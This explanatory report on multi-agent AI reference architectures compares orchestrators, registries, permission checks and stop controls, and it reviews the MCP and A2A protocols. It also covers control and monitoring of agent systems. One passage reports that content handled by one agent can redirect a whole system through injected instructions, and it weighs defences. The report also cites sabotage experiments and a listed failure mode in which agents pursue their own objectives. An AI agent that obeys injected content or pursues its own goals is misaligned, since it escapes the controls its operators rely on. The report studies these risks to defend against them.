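# Multi-agent reference architectures: how orchestrators, protocols, registries and message buses affect control and accountability

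## What a multi-agent reference architecture contains

A multi-agent reference architecture is a reusable template for building systems in which several AI agents work together. It specifies the components, what each one does and how they connect. Software companies and researchers have published a number of these templates since 2025, and a standards body wrote a comparable one for an earlier generation of software agents around 2000. Architects who adopt a template still have to choose products, write code and decide what each agent may do, but the template shapes those decisions because it determines the path requests take, where records accumulate and where someone could interrupt the work.

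### Agents, systems and templates

In current usage, an agent is a language model together with software that lets it work in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute study for an Australian government department, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and repeats. The model does the planning. The software around it, which the study calls the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The harness may also hold an action until a person approves it. A chatbot that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent under this definition because it has no loop.

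Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when a connection between them lets the behaviour of one depend on the others. Reid and colleagues call any such connection a link, and they include channels that nobody built for conversation. Two agents that read and write the same folder have a link, just as two agents that exchange messages do. That makes the category wider than it sounds. In mid-2026 the same authors asked industry representatives what they were running and found that few organisations connected agents on purpose, coding assistants that start their own worker agents being the main exception. Yet agents working for different employees could still meet through shared documents, calendars and codebases. (The authors thank ten people for these consultations, so the finding is a snapshot and no measure of how common anything is.)

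A reference architecture is only a description of a system, but it is easily confused with a framework, a protocol or a platform. A framework is code that developers build with, such as LangChain or AutoGen. A protocol is a set of rules for the form and order of messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers messages between agents and tools, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) covers messages between agents. A platform is a running product that a company can buy, such as Salesforce's Agentforce. A reference architecture can recommend a permission check before every payment, but only running code can block one, and two firms that follow the same template can end up with very different checks.

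### Microsoft's architecture, part by part

Microsoft's *Multi-Agent Reference Architecture* (2025) is a public guide for architects and engineers experienced in building agents. Microsoft bases its advice on systems it built with customers, and calls the guide opinionated but independent of any one technology. The guide gives no measurements of how those systems performed, so its recommendations rest on practitioners' judgement. The central chapter, *Reference Architecture* (2025), sets out the components.

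The user application logs the user in, checks the format of the input and displays the answer. The orchestrator receives each request, keeps track of the context, calls the other components and returns the response. A classifier identifies the user's intent and the agents that suit the request. It starts with cheap language-understanding software, moves to more expensive models when the result is uncertain, and returns "I don't know" if none of them finds an intent. It matches requests with agents using the agent registry, a maintained record of which agents exist and what they can do. A supervisor agent handles tasks too large for one agent. It breaks each task into pieces, assigns them to other agents, monitors progress and merges the results. The specialised agents below it each cover one domain, such as finance or healthcare, and may run alongside the orchestrator or remotely over a network.

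The remaining parts hold information or connect the system to the outside world. A knowledge layer contains documents and databases for the agents to consult. A storage layer keeps the conversation history, each agent's state and the registry's records. Microsoft expects the conversation history to serve as both a memory and an audit trail. An integration layer sits between the agents and outside tools, which an MCP server offers in a standard form. A security gateway inside that server checks who is making a request (authentication) and whether they are allowed to make it (authorisation), so it can refuse an agent's attempt to act outside the system.

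"Orchestrator" usually means the component that splits a task, chooses agents for the parts and combines their results. Microsoft gives the orchestrator all of that work in its introductory chapter on building blocks. In the central chapter, however, the classifier picks the agents, the supervisor splits the task and combines the results, and the orchestrator mostly passes material between them. Anyone investigating a bad choice of agent would therefore have to examine the orchestrator if the builders had followed the introductory chapter, or the classifier if they had followed the central one.

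Microsoft also publishes a sequence of 29 numbered steps for a complex request that needs two agents. Condensed, it runs as follows.

1. The user submits a query, and the user application forwards it to the orchestrator (steps 1–2).
2. The orchestrator loads the conversation history from storage (3–4).
3. The orchestrator passes the query to the classifier, which determines that the query needs several agents, gets two matching ones from the registry and returns the result (5–9).
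4. The orchestrator allocates space in the model's context window and sends the supervisor the request, with details of the two agents (10–11).
5. The supervisor divides the request according to the agents' domains and sends each agent its part (12–14).
6. Each agent queries the knowledge layer, writes a response and returns it (15–22).
7. The supervisor merges the two responses into one and returns it to the orchestrator (23–25).
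8. The orchestrator stores the interaction and sends the answer back through the user application (26–29).

In this sequence the agents look things up and write text. No step contains a tool call, a permission check or a person's approval, so the sequence doesn't cover actions such as moving money or changing a record. Microsoft covers these in a separate pattern, in which the agent asks the MCP server to run a tool and a policy engine checks the access rules and the parameters. The server then calls the tool with the approved input, writes the call and its result to an audit log, and returns the result to the agent. An architect has to combine the two diagrams carefully, because the policy engine can't check a call if an agent reaches the tool by another path.

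The orchestrator writes the interaction to storage at step 26, after both agents have finished, so a crash at step 20 would leave no trace in the conversation history of what the supervisor had asked the agents to do. Microsoft asks for a log entry for every orchestration and agent call, with a timestamp and the caller's identity, in the guide's security chapter, but no step in the sequence writes one. In the same chapter, Microsoft asks for a manual override that can pause or disable a whole class of agents. The list of components does not assign this duty to any of them, so a team that built exactly what the list describes could end up without the override.

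The guide also leaves open whether the components share one program, and the component diagram can look identical either way. In what Microsoft calls a modular monolith, the orchestrator and the agents run as a single application, and one set of controls covers them all. In a microservices design, each agent is a separate service, and the controls depend on registration and on contracts between services.

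### What recurs in other architectures, and what varies

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, wrote standards for software agents long before agents were built on language models. Its *Agent Management Specification* (FIPA, 2000) described an "agent platform" made up of the agents and the machines, operating system and management software they run on. Like Microsoft's components, FIPA's are logical roles that builders may combine or distribute.

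Each platform has exactly one agent management system, which is its central component. Every agent must register with it to obtain a valid identifier, and registration permits the agent to send and receive messages through the platform's message transport service. The management system can request that an agent quit and, if the agent does not, terminate it by force. It can also suspend an agent, and only the management system can resume one. While an agent is suspended, the transport service either stores its messages or forwards them.

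A separate component, the directory facilitator, works like the yellow pages: agents advertise their own services in it and search for those of others. The FIPA specification makes it mandatory, whereas the tutorial *FIPA Compliant Agents* lists it as optional. FIPA gave the facilitator no power over agents. It cannot guarantee that an entry is accurate or control an agent's life cycle, and an agent may refuse a request for a service it has advertised. FIPA thus separated whether an agent may take part from what it offers. Microsoft's registry handles both discovery and life-cycle management, so a reader of that design has to check whether a given entry allows an agent to take part or describes what it offers.

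FIPA required every agent to have at least one owner but made the owner's name optional in the management system's records, so a valid registration could omit the name an investigator would want first. It also let agents exchange messages directly by any means they supported, so removing an agent's access to the transport service did not necessarily stop it from communicating with other agents.

*From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) builds its architecture outwards from the core of a single agent, which contains the language model. A control layer around the core holds the planner, policy logic, retry rules, and circuit breakers, which halt a failing process. Further layers hold memory and tools. Governance and observability (access rights, audit logs, traces, spending limits) apply to every layer. Alenezi based the design partly on vendors' product documents, treating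 them as information about engineering practice, not as evidence of performance. The design's firmest rule is that every action with side effects must pass through a policy gateway, so the model never calls a tool directly.

The control loop that Alenezi sketches in the same paper shows why the rule is needed. If the model proposes a step that violates policy, the software repairs the step and continues, with no second check before the tool runs. A gateway in front of the tool would catch a bad repair.

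| Duty | Microsoft | FIPA | Alenezi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a task and combining results | Supervisor agent in the central chapter, orchestrator in the chapter on building blocks | No component | Planner in the control layer |
| Finding agents or tools | Agent registry | Management system for names, directory facilitator for services | Tool registry |
| Carrying messages | Requests through the orchestrator, or a message broker | Message transport service | No separate component |
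| Checking permission | MCP server and policy engine, for tool calls | Management system, for access to message transport | Policy gateway, for every action with side effects |
| Keeping records | Conversation history, agent state, audit log | Directory of registered agents, with optional fields for owner and state | Memory layer, traces and audit logs |
| Stopping an agent | Manual override, assigned to no component | Management system, by force if necessary | Circuit breakers and a limit on the number of steps |

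All three designs contain some kind of directory. Microsoft's lists agents, FIPA's lists agents and their services, and Alenezi's lists tools. All three also contain a permission check, and these differ in ways that have more serious consequences. FIPA's check governs who may send messages, and once an agent has passed it, the access rule doesn't restrict what each message contains. Microsoft's and Alenezi's checks govern particular actions. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) puts a policy unit inside the orchestration layer, next to the unit that plans the work, so the rules can shape a plan before any agent starts. But because the planner and the rules share a layer, a fault there could affect both, unless the tools have their own check.

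The three differ most on the power to stop an agent. FIPA's specification from 2000 is the most explicit. It names the component that can terminate an agent, and it distinguishes a request to stop from an order that the agent cannot ignore. This clarity is easier to achieve when agents run on a platform with a single managing authority, as FIPA's did. An agent that another company runs on its own machines has no such authority above it.

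### A refund, and four terms

Suppose a customer asks a shop for a refund on a $480 order. The shop's orchestrator calls three agents. An orders agent looks up the purchase. A courier's agent, which another company runs, confirms that the returned parcel has arrived. A payments agent sends the money. Shop policy allows automatic refunds up to $500, and a staff member must approve larger ones. However, the payments agent's account has permission to send up to $10,000.

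A request for $480 causes no problem. But the orchestrator could misplace a decimal point and request $4,800. If the $500 rule exists only in the orchestrator's instructions, the payments agent can still pay that amount. Its account will release any payment between $500 and $10,000, even though the shop has forbidden the system to send that much automatically.

Authority is the set of actions that a person, organisation or agent is permitted to take. It comes from a principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts, which here is the shop. The payments agent's authority to act alone therefore ends at $500, although its account makes it technically possible to go up to $10,000. Engineers tend to use the word "permission" for both limits, which hides the $9,500 difference between them. Reid and colleagues point out that the problem grows when agents can create or instruct other agents, because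 each handover has to pass on the right portion of authority, generally a smaller one.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which component did what, in what order and on whose instruction. After the $4,800 payment, the bank record shows only that the payments agent paid. To find the fault, somebody needs to see that the orders agent returned 480 and the orchestrator then sent 4,800. Even good records may not identify a single component at fault because, as Reid and colleagues note, some failures arise from the interaction of agents that each behaved as designed.

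Control is people's ability to limit what an agent does, and to hold or stop an action in time to make a difference. The shop's staff control the $4,800 payment if they can freeze it before the money leaves, but not if they learn of it the next morning and can only ask for the money back. Agents act so quickly that a person watching a screen with a stop button within reach may still have very little control.

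Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain an action, put it right and bear the consequences. An agent cannot fill that role. Reid and colleagues observe that agents' identities are transient and that dismissal and liability do not deter them. They argue that each agent needs a responsible party who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. In the refund example, the responsible party for two of the agents works at the shop, but the one for the courier's agent works at another company. The example therefore falls outside the simplest of the three governance tiers that Reid and colleagues distinguish, in which a single organisation governs every agent.

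A shop can have one of these without the others. Perfect logs do not help a customer if nobody has the job of reading them and paying compensation. A named manager who must answer for the payments agent but cannot pause it is blamed for events she cannot control.

### Which components matter for safety

A component is relevant to safety if changing it alters what an agent may do, what people can know, or what they can stop. The payments account is relevant because lowering its limit from $10,000 to $500 rules out a range of payments. A log is relevant because without it nobody can trace the misplaced decimal point, and a pause switch is relevant because it affects what staff can stop. Moving the shop's conversation history to a faster database is not relevant to safety if the same records are kept for the same length of time and the same people can read them, though the customer may notice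 the difference in speed.

A classifier that only routes requests, holding no account and calling no outside tool, is a harder case. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) lists the router-worker design, in which a central router sends requests to specialised workers, as one of the two most frequent in studies of deployed systems on one framework platform. Some authors do not call this design "autonomous", because the number of model calls is fixed in advance rather than determined by a model. Reid and colleagues likewise describe routers in customer service as fairly tame, because the router usually makes one handover, often with only one agent active at a time, and passes on the whole original request, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. One could reasonably conclude that a bad classifier does no harm beyond poor service.

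Whether that is right depends on the agents behind the classifier. Suppose the customer writes, "It came broken and I want this sorted out." One classifier labels the message a delivery complaint and sends it to the orders agent and the courier's agent. Another labels it a refund and brings in the payments agent. Neither classifier changes any agent's authority, but the second connects the message to an account that can release $10,000. If the shop checks for fraud only on the refund route, a payment request sent down another route also misses the check. The classifier passes the test if the routes differ in authority or safeguards, because changing it then changes what the system may do in response to a given message. It does not pass if every route leads to agents that can only look up opening hours.

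Microsoft's guide handles unclear messages differently in two places. In its list of components, the classifier returns "I don't know" when it finds no intent. In its separate routing pattern, a low-confidence query goes to a larger model, which picks a best match, and the orchestrator routes the request accordingly; the pattern has no option to report that nothing matches. A shop that copied the routing pattern would therefore send every unclear message to some agent, occasionally the one that makes payments, whereas a shop that copied the component list could decline the message or pass it to staff.

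The classification also affects what people can know. Microsoft advises builders to record the orchestrator's planning and its choice of agents as well as its final answers. If the shop keeps only the answers, an investigator will see that the payments agent received the request but won't be able to find out why.

The shop could rely much less on its classifier, without changing it, by capping the payments account at $500 per refund. A wrong label could still cause a refund the customer should not have had, but no single automatic refund could exceed the policy limit.

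## Orchestration: who decides which agent does what

A classifier that picks an agent for a message makes only that decision. Splitting a task among several agents also requires decisions about the order of the parts, whether the answers are good enough and when to stop. In orchestration, one component makes all these decisions. Architects can instead spread them among the agents. This choice determines where the plan is kept, who can change it and where a person could interrupt the work.

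### Four ways to divide the decisions

For the $480 refund, routing would send the customer's message to a single agent, which must finish the job alone or report that it can't. An orchestrator keeps control of the task. It asks the orders agent about the purchase, waits for the answer, asks the courier's agent about the parcel, and only then tells the payments agent to pay.

In a handoff design, one agent is in charge at a time and chooses which agent takes over next, so there is no central orchestrator. The orders agent confirms the purchase and passes the conversation to the courier's agent, which passes it to the payments agent.

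In choreography, agents react to events and nothing directs them. For example, the courier's agent announces that a parcel has arrived, and the payments agent has a rule to pay whenever such an announcement matches an approved return. The sequence of steps results from the agents' combined rules and is not contained in any one component.

| Pattern | Who holds the plan | Who can change it | Where a person can intervene |
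|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | No one, beyond a list that matches kinds of request with agents | The developers who maintain the list | Before the message reaches the agent, or inside that agent |
| Orchestration | The orchestrator | Developers, if the plan is code; the model, during the task, if a model plans | At the orchestrator, on the whole plan or before any step |
| Handoff | The agent in charge, for its own stretch of the task | Each agent in turn | At each transfer, if staff can tell which agent is in charge |
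| Choreography | No single component | Any team that edits its own agent's rules | At each agent, or at the infrastructure that carries the events |

Choreography is the hardest of these to supervise. If the shop adds an agent that awards loyalty points whenever a parcel arrives, the refund process changes even though nobody edited it. Staff can still halt refunds by pausing the payments agent, but they have to know that the loyalty agent listens for the same event. The advantage of choreography is that it has no central component whose failure would stop the whole system.

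### Plans in code and plans by a model

An orchestrator can be an ordinary program. Developers write the steps and the branches ("if the parcel has arrived and the amount is under $500, pay; otherwise put the case in the staff queue"), and language models work only inside the steps. Anyone with access to the code can read the plan before the system runs, and the plan changes only when developers release a new version. *Designing Multi-Agent Intelligence* (Liu, Rotta and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft account of the component design in its reference architecture, recommends version numbers for the orchestrator's configuration as well as each agent, so that an update to one agent can't change the whole system unnoticed. People can intervene at checkpoints, where the workflow stops for inspection. Some workflow products stop on every run, and others stop only when a decision is critical or the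 system's confidence falls below a threshold. Nobody looks at the intermediate results between checkpoints.

The alternative is to have a model read the request and write the plan during the task. The model can add steps, and in some designs it revises the plan after each round of results. Developers then control the instructions, which agents are available and the limits on them, but no longer the plan. A manager may still approve a plan before work starts, but her approval covers only the version she saw. Vendors have been moving in this direction. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System*, which surveys 22 systems, finds that products sold as "copilots" typically ask the user to confirm each step, while products with the newer label "agent" tend to carry out several steps planned by a model and show the user the outcome.

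Microsoft's field report *Orchestration Patterns for Multi-Agent Systems* (June 2026) describes why one large retailer moved away from simple routing. Its chatbot sent each query to exactly one agent, and all the agents ran inside a single application. This was fast and predictable, but other teams couldn't reuse the agents, and one team had to maintain them all. Microsoft's engineers and the retailer considered three replacements. The first kept the router but ran the agents as separate services. The second was a group chat where the agents share one conversation and a manager component picks the next speaker, decides when to stop and brings in a human. They chose the third, a coordinator that can call several agents for one request, in sequence or in parallel, and merge their answers.

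Brief first tests of the retailer's coordinator showed "notable overhead" with only two agents, even though it had taken over the work of the model that used to detect the customer's intent. Planning and remote calls both contributed, and recognising abusive or off-topic messages added more. The size of the delay is unknown because Microsoft gives no latency figures. The team had not yet tuned the prompts, and the engagement ended before anyone could benchmark the competing frameworks. According to the report, the retailer chose a coordinator so that it could reuse agents and give each one a clear owner, not to make them easier to control.

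### How far a central check contains errors

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether central coordination keeps errors from spreading. They compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements. In the independent arrangement, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers end to end. In the centralised one, an orchestrator assigned work and cross-checked the results over several rounds. In the decentralised one, agents debated with one another, and the hybrid combined an orchestrator with some direct contact between agents. They tested all five setups with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, ranging from financial analysis to crafting objects in Minecraft. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same across the resulting 260 configurations (one model had been withdrawn before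 the last two benchmarks).

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Extra turns compared with one agent | Error amplification in the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Central | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The last column is an indication of how much extra work coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the tokens in the execution traces. It does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as one agent, or that an orchestrator cuts this to about four times. For the share of tasks that fail, Kim and colleagues put the increase over a single agent at a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Based on the average success rates in the table, 53.4% of tasks fail with a single agent, 63.0% with independent agents (a factor of 1.18) and 53.7% with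 a central orchestrator. The orchestrator thus brought a group of agents back to about the level of one agent, but the group took nearly four times as many turns.

The gap between 17.2 and 4.4 reflects the lack of any check as much as the lack of an orchestrator, because the program that joined the independent agents' answers did not compare them or take a vote. The debating agents had no orchestrator but did check one another, and they completed slightly more tasks than the orchestrated agents. The orchestrated agents were better at keeping track of information. They left out facts established earlier in 8.3% of cases, compared with 11.2% for the debating agents and 24.1% for the independent ones.

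In the team's statistical model, error amplification had no significant relation to success once the other measures were included (p = 0.658). This is weak evidence, because the model included only five amplification values, one per arrangement, each used for all benchmarks.

A formula in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows where a benefit from central checking would have to come from. Suppose *n* agents each make an error with probability *p*, and the orchestrator catches a share *d* of the errors before they reach the final answer. The whole task then fails with probability

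1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

With four agents and an error rate of 5%, the formula gives 18.5% if the orchestrator catches no errors and 4.9% if it catches three-quarters of them. All of the gain comes from *d*, so an orchestrator that only collects and forwards answers, which has a *d* of zero, is no better than none. The formula also implies that four agents can't fail more than four times as often as one, which is further reason not to read 17.2 as a failure rate.

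It assumes that the agents' errors are independent and that the orchestrator makes no mistakes, and neither holds in real systems. Agents built on the same model may make errors on the same input. If the orchestrator gives a wrong instruction in 2% of tasks and nothing downstream catches it, the system fails in at least 2% of tasks, however well the orchestrator checks the other agents.

Results depended heavily on the task. Central orchestration scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel, but 50.3% lower in Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before. Extra agents helped less as the single agent got better, and the benefit disappeared once the single agent's success rate reached about 45%. Of the study's findings, this one held up best in the team's robustness checks. The strongest models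 tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Newer models pass that threshold on more tasks, so accuracy alone is probably a weaker reason for orchestration now.

### What goes wrong in orchestrated systems

Success rates don't show which decisions failed. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six experts read 150 execution traces and sort the failures into 14 types. The researchers checked a language model against human annotators, then used it to label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks.

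System design problems made up 44.2% of the failures. The most common were agents repeating completed steps (15.7%), failing to notice that the task was finished (12.4%) and disregarding the task's requirements (11.8%). Breakdowns between agents accounted for another 32.3%, and missing, careless or premature final checks for 23.5%. An orchestrator is responsible for tracking what is done and deciding when to stop, so many of these failures are orchestration failures.

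An experiment with ChatDev, a system in which agents play roles in a software company, supports that reading. The product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive agent had agreed. When Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive agent the final say, task success rose by 9.4% with the same underlying model. Adding a check of the finished program against the original objective raised it by 15.6%. At least in this system, then, who may declare a task finished affects how often tasks succeed, though many still failed after both changes.

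Many of the checkers in these systems looked only at superficial features, such as whether the code compiled, even though they were instructed to verify it thoroughly. One chess program passed review but did not work, because nobody had tested it against the rules of chess.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) moves record-keeping, verification and the decision to stop out of the model and into fixed code, leaving the model to reason about causes. It claims that this eliminates two of these categories, design and verification failures, which make up over two-thirds of the total. Fixed code can prevent a finished step from running again, but it is less clear how it would prevent a model from disregarding the task's requirements within a step, another design failure. Coded checks also catch only the errors their author thought of.

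The arrangement also affects which failures are likely. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a strict pipeline in which the later agents produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. It also describes a debate among equals in which pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. Each is a single case, but both fit the way the agents were arranged, because a pipeline gives later agents no occasion to question earlier ones and a debate rewards agreement.

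*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied only agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. Three of the 14 failure types, including repeated steps, require a shared process, so they do not arise when each agent keeps its own private context. Other failures occur instead, such as nobody discovering an agent that could have done the job. The courier's agent in the refund example keeps its own private context, so the shop can't assume that the published percentages apply to it.

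For systems under a single organisation, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute study, name six ways to fail:

- an error by one agent spreads through the others;
- agents misread messages, lose information or talk in circles;
- agents built on similar models share the same weakness;
- agents reinforce one another's mistakes instead of judging independently;
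- an agent makes wrong assumptions about what another one knows or is trying to do;
- agents pursue their own objectives at the expense of the whole.

They rate a system with a central orchestrator as highly exposed to the first three and less exposed to the rest, based on expert judgement rather than measurement.

Reid and colleagues illustrate how an error spreads with a forecasting agent that misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. The purchasing agent uses the figure without checking it and places rush orders for enough material to make 105,000 units. An orchestrator could catch the error if it compared the forecast with last quarter's sales, but not if it merely forwarded the number. Reid and colleagues add that the agents under an orchestrator generally don't see the whole task. These agents therefore have little chance of noticing if the orchestrator divides a job badly or picks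 the wrong specialist.

### Faulty agents and damaged messages

An early experiment seemed to favour hierarchy. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) sabotaged one agent in each of six existing systems, two for each of three structures. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts, and the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance dropped by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones, where all the agents talk to each other, and 23.7% in linear chains.

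The ranking does not cover faulty orchestrators, because in both hierarchical systems the sabotaged agent was a subordinate, a debater in one and a problem-solver in the other. The agents at the top, a judge and a critic, worked normally. Huang and colleagues attribute these systems' resilience to the top agent always receiving several versions of an answer from agents doing the same subtask. An orchestrator that gives each part of a job to one specialist, as the shop's does, receives only one version of each part.

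Two years later, a much larger experiment reversed the ranking. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or corrupted the messages between agents without altering the agents themselves. Over more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, flat systems completed 53.0% of tasks under these faults, compared with 3.3% for sequential systems and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

Nearly all of that difference arose where an agent hands its evidence to the agent that checks or decides. When that message failed to arrive, flat systems did about 66.5 percentage points better than the others, because the deciding agent could still get the evidence by another path. When the fault affected an instruction or a tool's result earlier in the workflow, the structures differed by less than 0.7 points. Switching to a flat structure fixed 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs, while switching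 models fixed at most 4.5%.

The two experiments test different faults, so they don't strictly contradict each other, and one explanation covers both. A second, unaffected source of the same information protected the result. The 2024 hierarchies had such a source, while the 2026 hierarchies mostly lacked one. Architects should therefore check whether an orchestrator has another way to obtain the facts it uses to make decisions, which the shape of the diagram doesn't show.

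Liu and colleagues claim that failures in one agent "do not cascade across the entire system", because the orchestrator can retry or turn to another agent. This works when an agent crashes, but nothing triggers a retry when an agent returns a plausible but wrong result. Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7% of the failures for which they had complete records gave no immediate signal. The share was 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing but the rest remained readable.

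### The case for a single point of control

Many architects would still prefer a single orchestrator because it makes control easier. They argue that every task passes through it, so people who supervise the orchestrator supervise the system. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) identifies three places for a check in a multi-agent system: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for calling the result complete. An orchestrator puts all three in one place instead of spreading them across the system, as choreography does. But the argument holds only if every task does pass through the orchestrator, the orchestrator can tell data from instructions in what the agents send back, and people can follow its plan.

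Agents can affect one another without going through the orchestrator, by using shared folders, calendars or direct messages. Adimulam and colleagues permit this and assign a control unit in the orchestration layer to supervise it, but the unit can supervise only the interactions it learns of. At the retailer in Microsoft's field report, two teams built separate coordinators, and the design lets several coordinators call the same agents. Pausing one coordinator would not stop an agent from working for the other, and neither coordinator has the full record of what a shared agent has done. A gateway between the coordinators and the agents checks credentials and traces requests, and it comes closer to a single point of control than either coordinator does. An organization is in a much better position if it has one orchestrator and its agents accept requests from nowhere else.

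Triedman and colleagues reported in 2025 that content handled by one agent can redirect a whole multi-agent system. A language model takes in both its instructions and its working material as text, with no dependable boundary between them, so material that an agent reads and passes upward can influence what the orchestrator does next. Centralisation makes this more dangerous, because a misdirected orchestrator can call on every agent under it.

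Each available defence has a drawback. Fixing the plan in code before any agent reads outside material prevents that material from adding a step, but the system then can't change the plan when an agent finds something unexpected. Requiring agents to return a few fixed fields, such as an amount and a date, leaves less room for stray instructions but also excludes other details, such as a parcel arriving with a broken seal. Wrong values can still get through, because the amount field accepts 4,800 even when the correct figure is 480.

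Huang and colleagues added an inspector agent to review and correct messages, and they told the other agents to challenge what they received. In the more vulnerable systems, these changes recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. But the test involved ordinary errors, not text written to take control, and the inspector is a language model with the same weakness as the one it protects. Its reviews also require extra model calls. Liu and colleagues recommend validating inputs, restricting each agent's access and isolating sensitive data, but don't estimate the cost or effectiveness of these measures. Of the three, only restricting access still works after the orchestrator has been misled; the $500 cap on the payments account, for example, would still apply.

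**People can follow an orchestrator's plan if it is code.** If a model writes the plan, it may be short enough to read, but the record of what the system then does is too long. The 150 traces that Cemri and colleagues studied averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. Nobody could do that while a customer waits for a refund. The stated plan is also an unreliable guide to what the system does, since mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions made up 13.2% of all failures in that study. A supervisor learns more from seeing the few steps that matter, including the actual request to the payments agent, than from reading a well-written plan.

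Even where all three conditions hold, concentrating decisions in one component creates a single point of failure. If the orchestrator crashes, the agents receive no further work, and someone has to work out which steps they had completed. Saved checkpoints, which Adimulam and colleagues include in their design, make a restart possible. An orchestrator that keeps running with a wrong plan is worse than one that crashes, because its requests still look legitimate to every agent.

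It is less clear than this suggests how capable the orchestrator has to be. Kim and colleagues found that strong worker models under a weak orchestrator outperformed weak workers under a strong one on a web-research benchmark, in all three model families they tested. The result covers average success on one kind of task and doesn't show what happens when the orchestrator makes a serious mistake.

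The shop can guard against such a mistake and keep its orchestrator. Before paying a refund, the payments service could look up the order total directly in the shop's database and refuse any amount that exceeds it. The orchestrator would still decide when to request a refund, but a request for $4,800 against a $480 order would fail, whether it resulted from a misplaced decimal point or a misleading document.

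## Protocols: what messages between agents carry and what they leave out

The mistaken refund request reaches the payments service with an order number and an amount, but not the source of the amount. A protocol determines what information a request includes. The receiver and anyone inspecting the traffic have to find any other information elsewhere or do without it.

Most architectures specify MCP for connecting an agent to tools and A2A for connecting it to other agents, and one job can involve both. In an example from AI Central's *Protocols in Production*, a customer-support agent fetches an account history through MCP and hands the case to a billing agent through A2A. The billing agent then connects to the payment system through MCP.

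### Calling a tool through MCP

MCP messages pass between a client, which belongs to the software around the agent, and a server, which offers tools such as a database search or a payment. In the previous version of the protocol, client and server began with a handshake to agree on a protocol version and exchange capabilities. A server on the web could then issue a session ID, which the client repeated in every later request. The current version, dated 2026-07-28, removes both the handshake and the session ID (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* explains that they were removed because a session tied the client to the one machine that held it in memory, so operators could not easily spread a heavy load over many machines.

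Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) now requires each request to be self-contained. A request must include the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and the server must reject it if either is missing. The server must not infer anything from earlier requests, even those on the same connection. A client can make an optional discovery call to find out what a server supports before doing anything else.

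To pay the refund, the payments agent's client first requests the server's list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, usually a plain-language description, and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The shop's refund tool might take an order number and a whole number of cents. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool, and the client sends a call with the tool's name and the arguments. The server runs the tool and returns the result. It can also return an error that the model may be able to correct, or a notice that it needs more input, such as a person's confirmation. If more input is needed, the client collects the answer and resends the whole call with the answer attached.

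The shop can put its refund limit in the tool's schema. If a developer caps the amount at 50,000 cents ($500), a call for $4,800 would fail, because Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate all inputs. The list of tools may also vary with the caller's credentials, so the shop could offer a second tool, for larger refunds, only to the software its staff use. But someone at the shop has to set up these restrictions, since a schema that accepts any whole number is also valid.

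MCP places lighter obligations on the agent's side than on the server's. Servers must validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. On the client's side, a person should be able to refuse a call, and the client should ask for confirmation before a sensitive operation and log tool use. In technical standards, an implementer may depart from a "should" for a good reason, but not from a "must". A shop could therefore pay refunds with no approval and no log on the agent's side and still comply with MCP.

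The new design also leaves a risk of duplicate payments. If the connection breaks before the response arrives, the client has to resend the request as a new one with a new ID, and nothing in the core protocol marks it as a repeat. If the server had already paid the $480, it could pay again. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, and TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". The shop can prevent a double payment by adding a refund reference to the tool's arguments and refusing a second payment with the same reference.

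### Giving another agent a task through A2A

An MCP client receives a schema for every tool it can call. A2A is for working with agents whose internal workings the caller can't see. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this principle opaque execution, meaning that agents work together using their declared abilities and the information they exchange, without sharing their plans or tools. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts both protocols, reduces A2A to four objects: the agent card, the task, the message and the artifact, which is the task's output.

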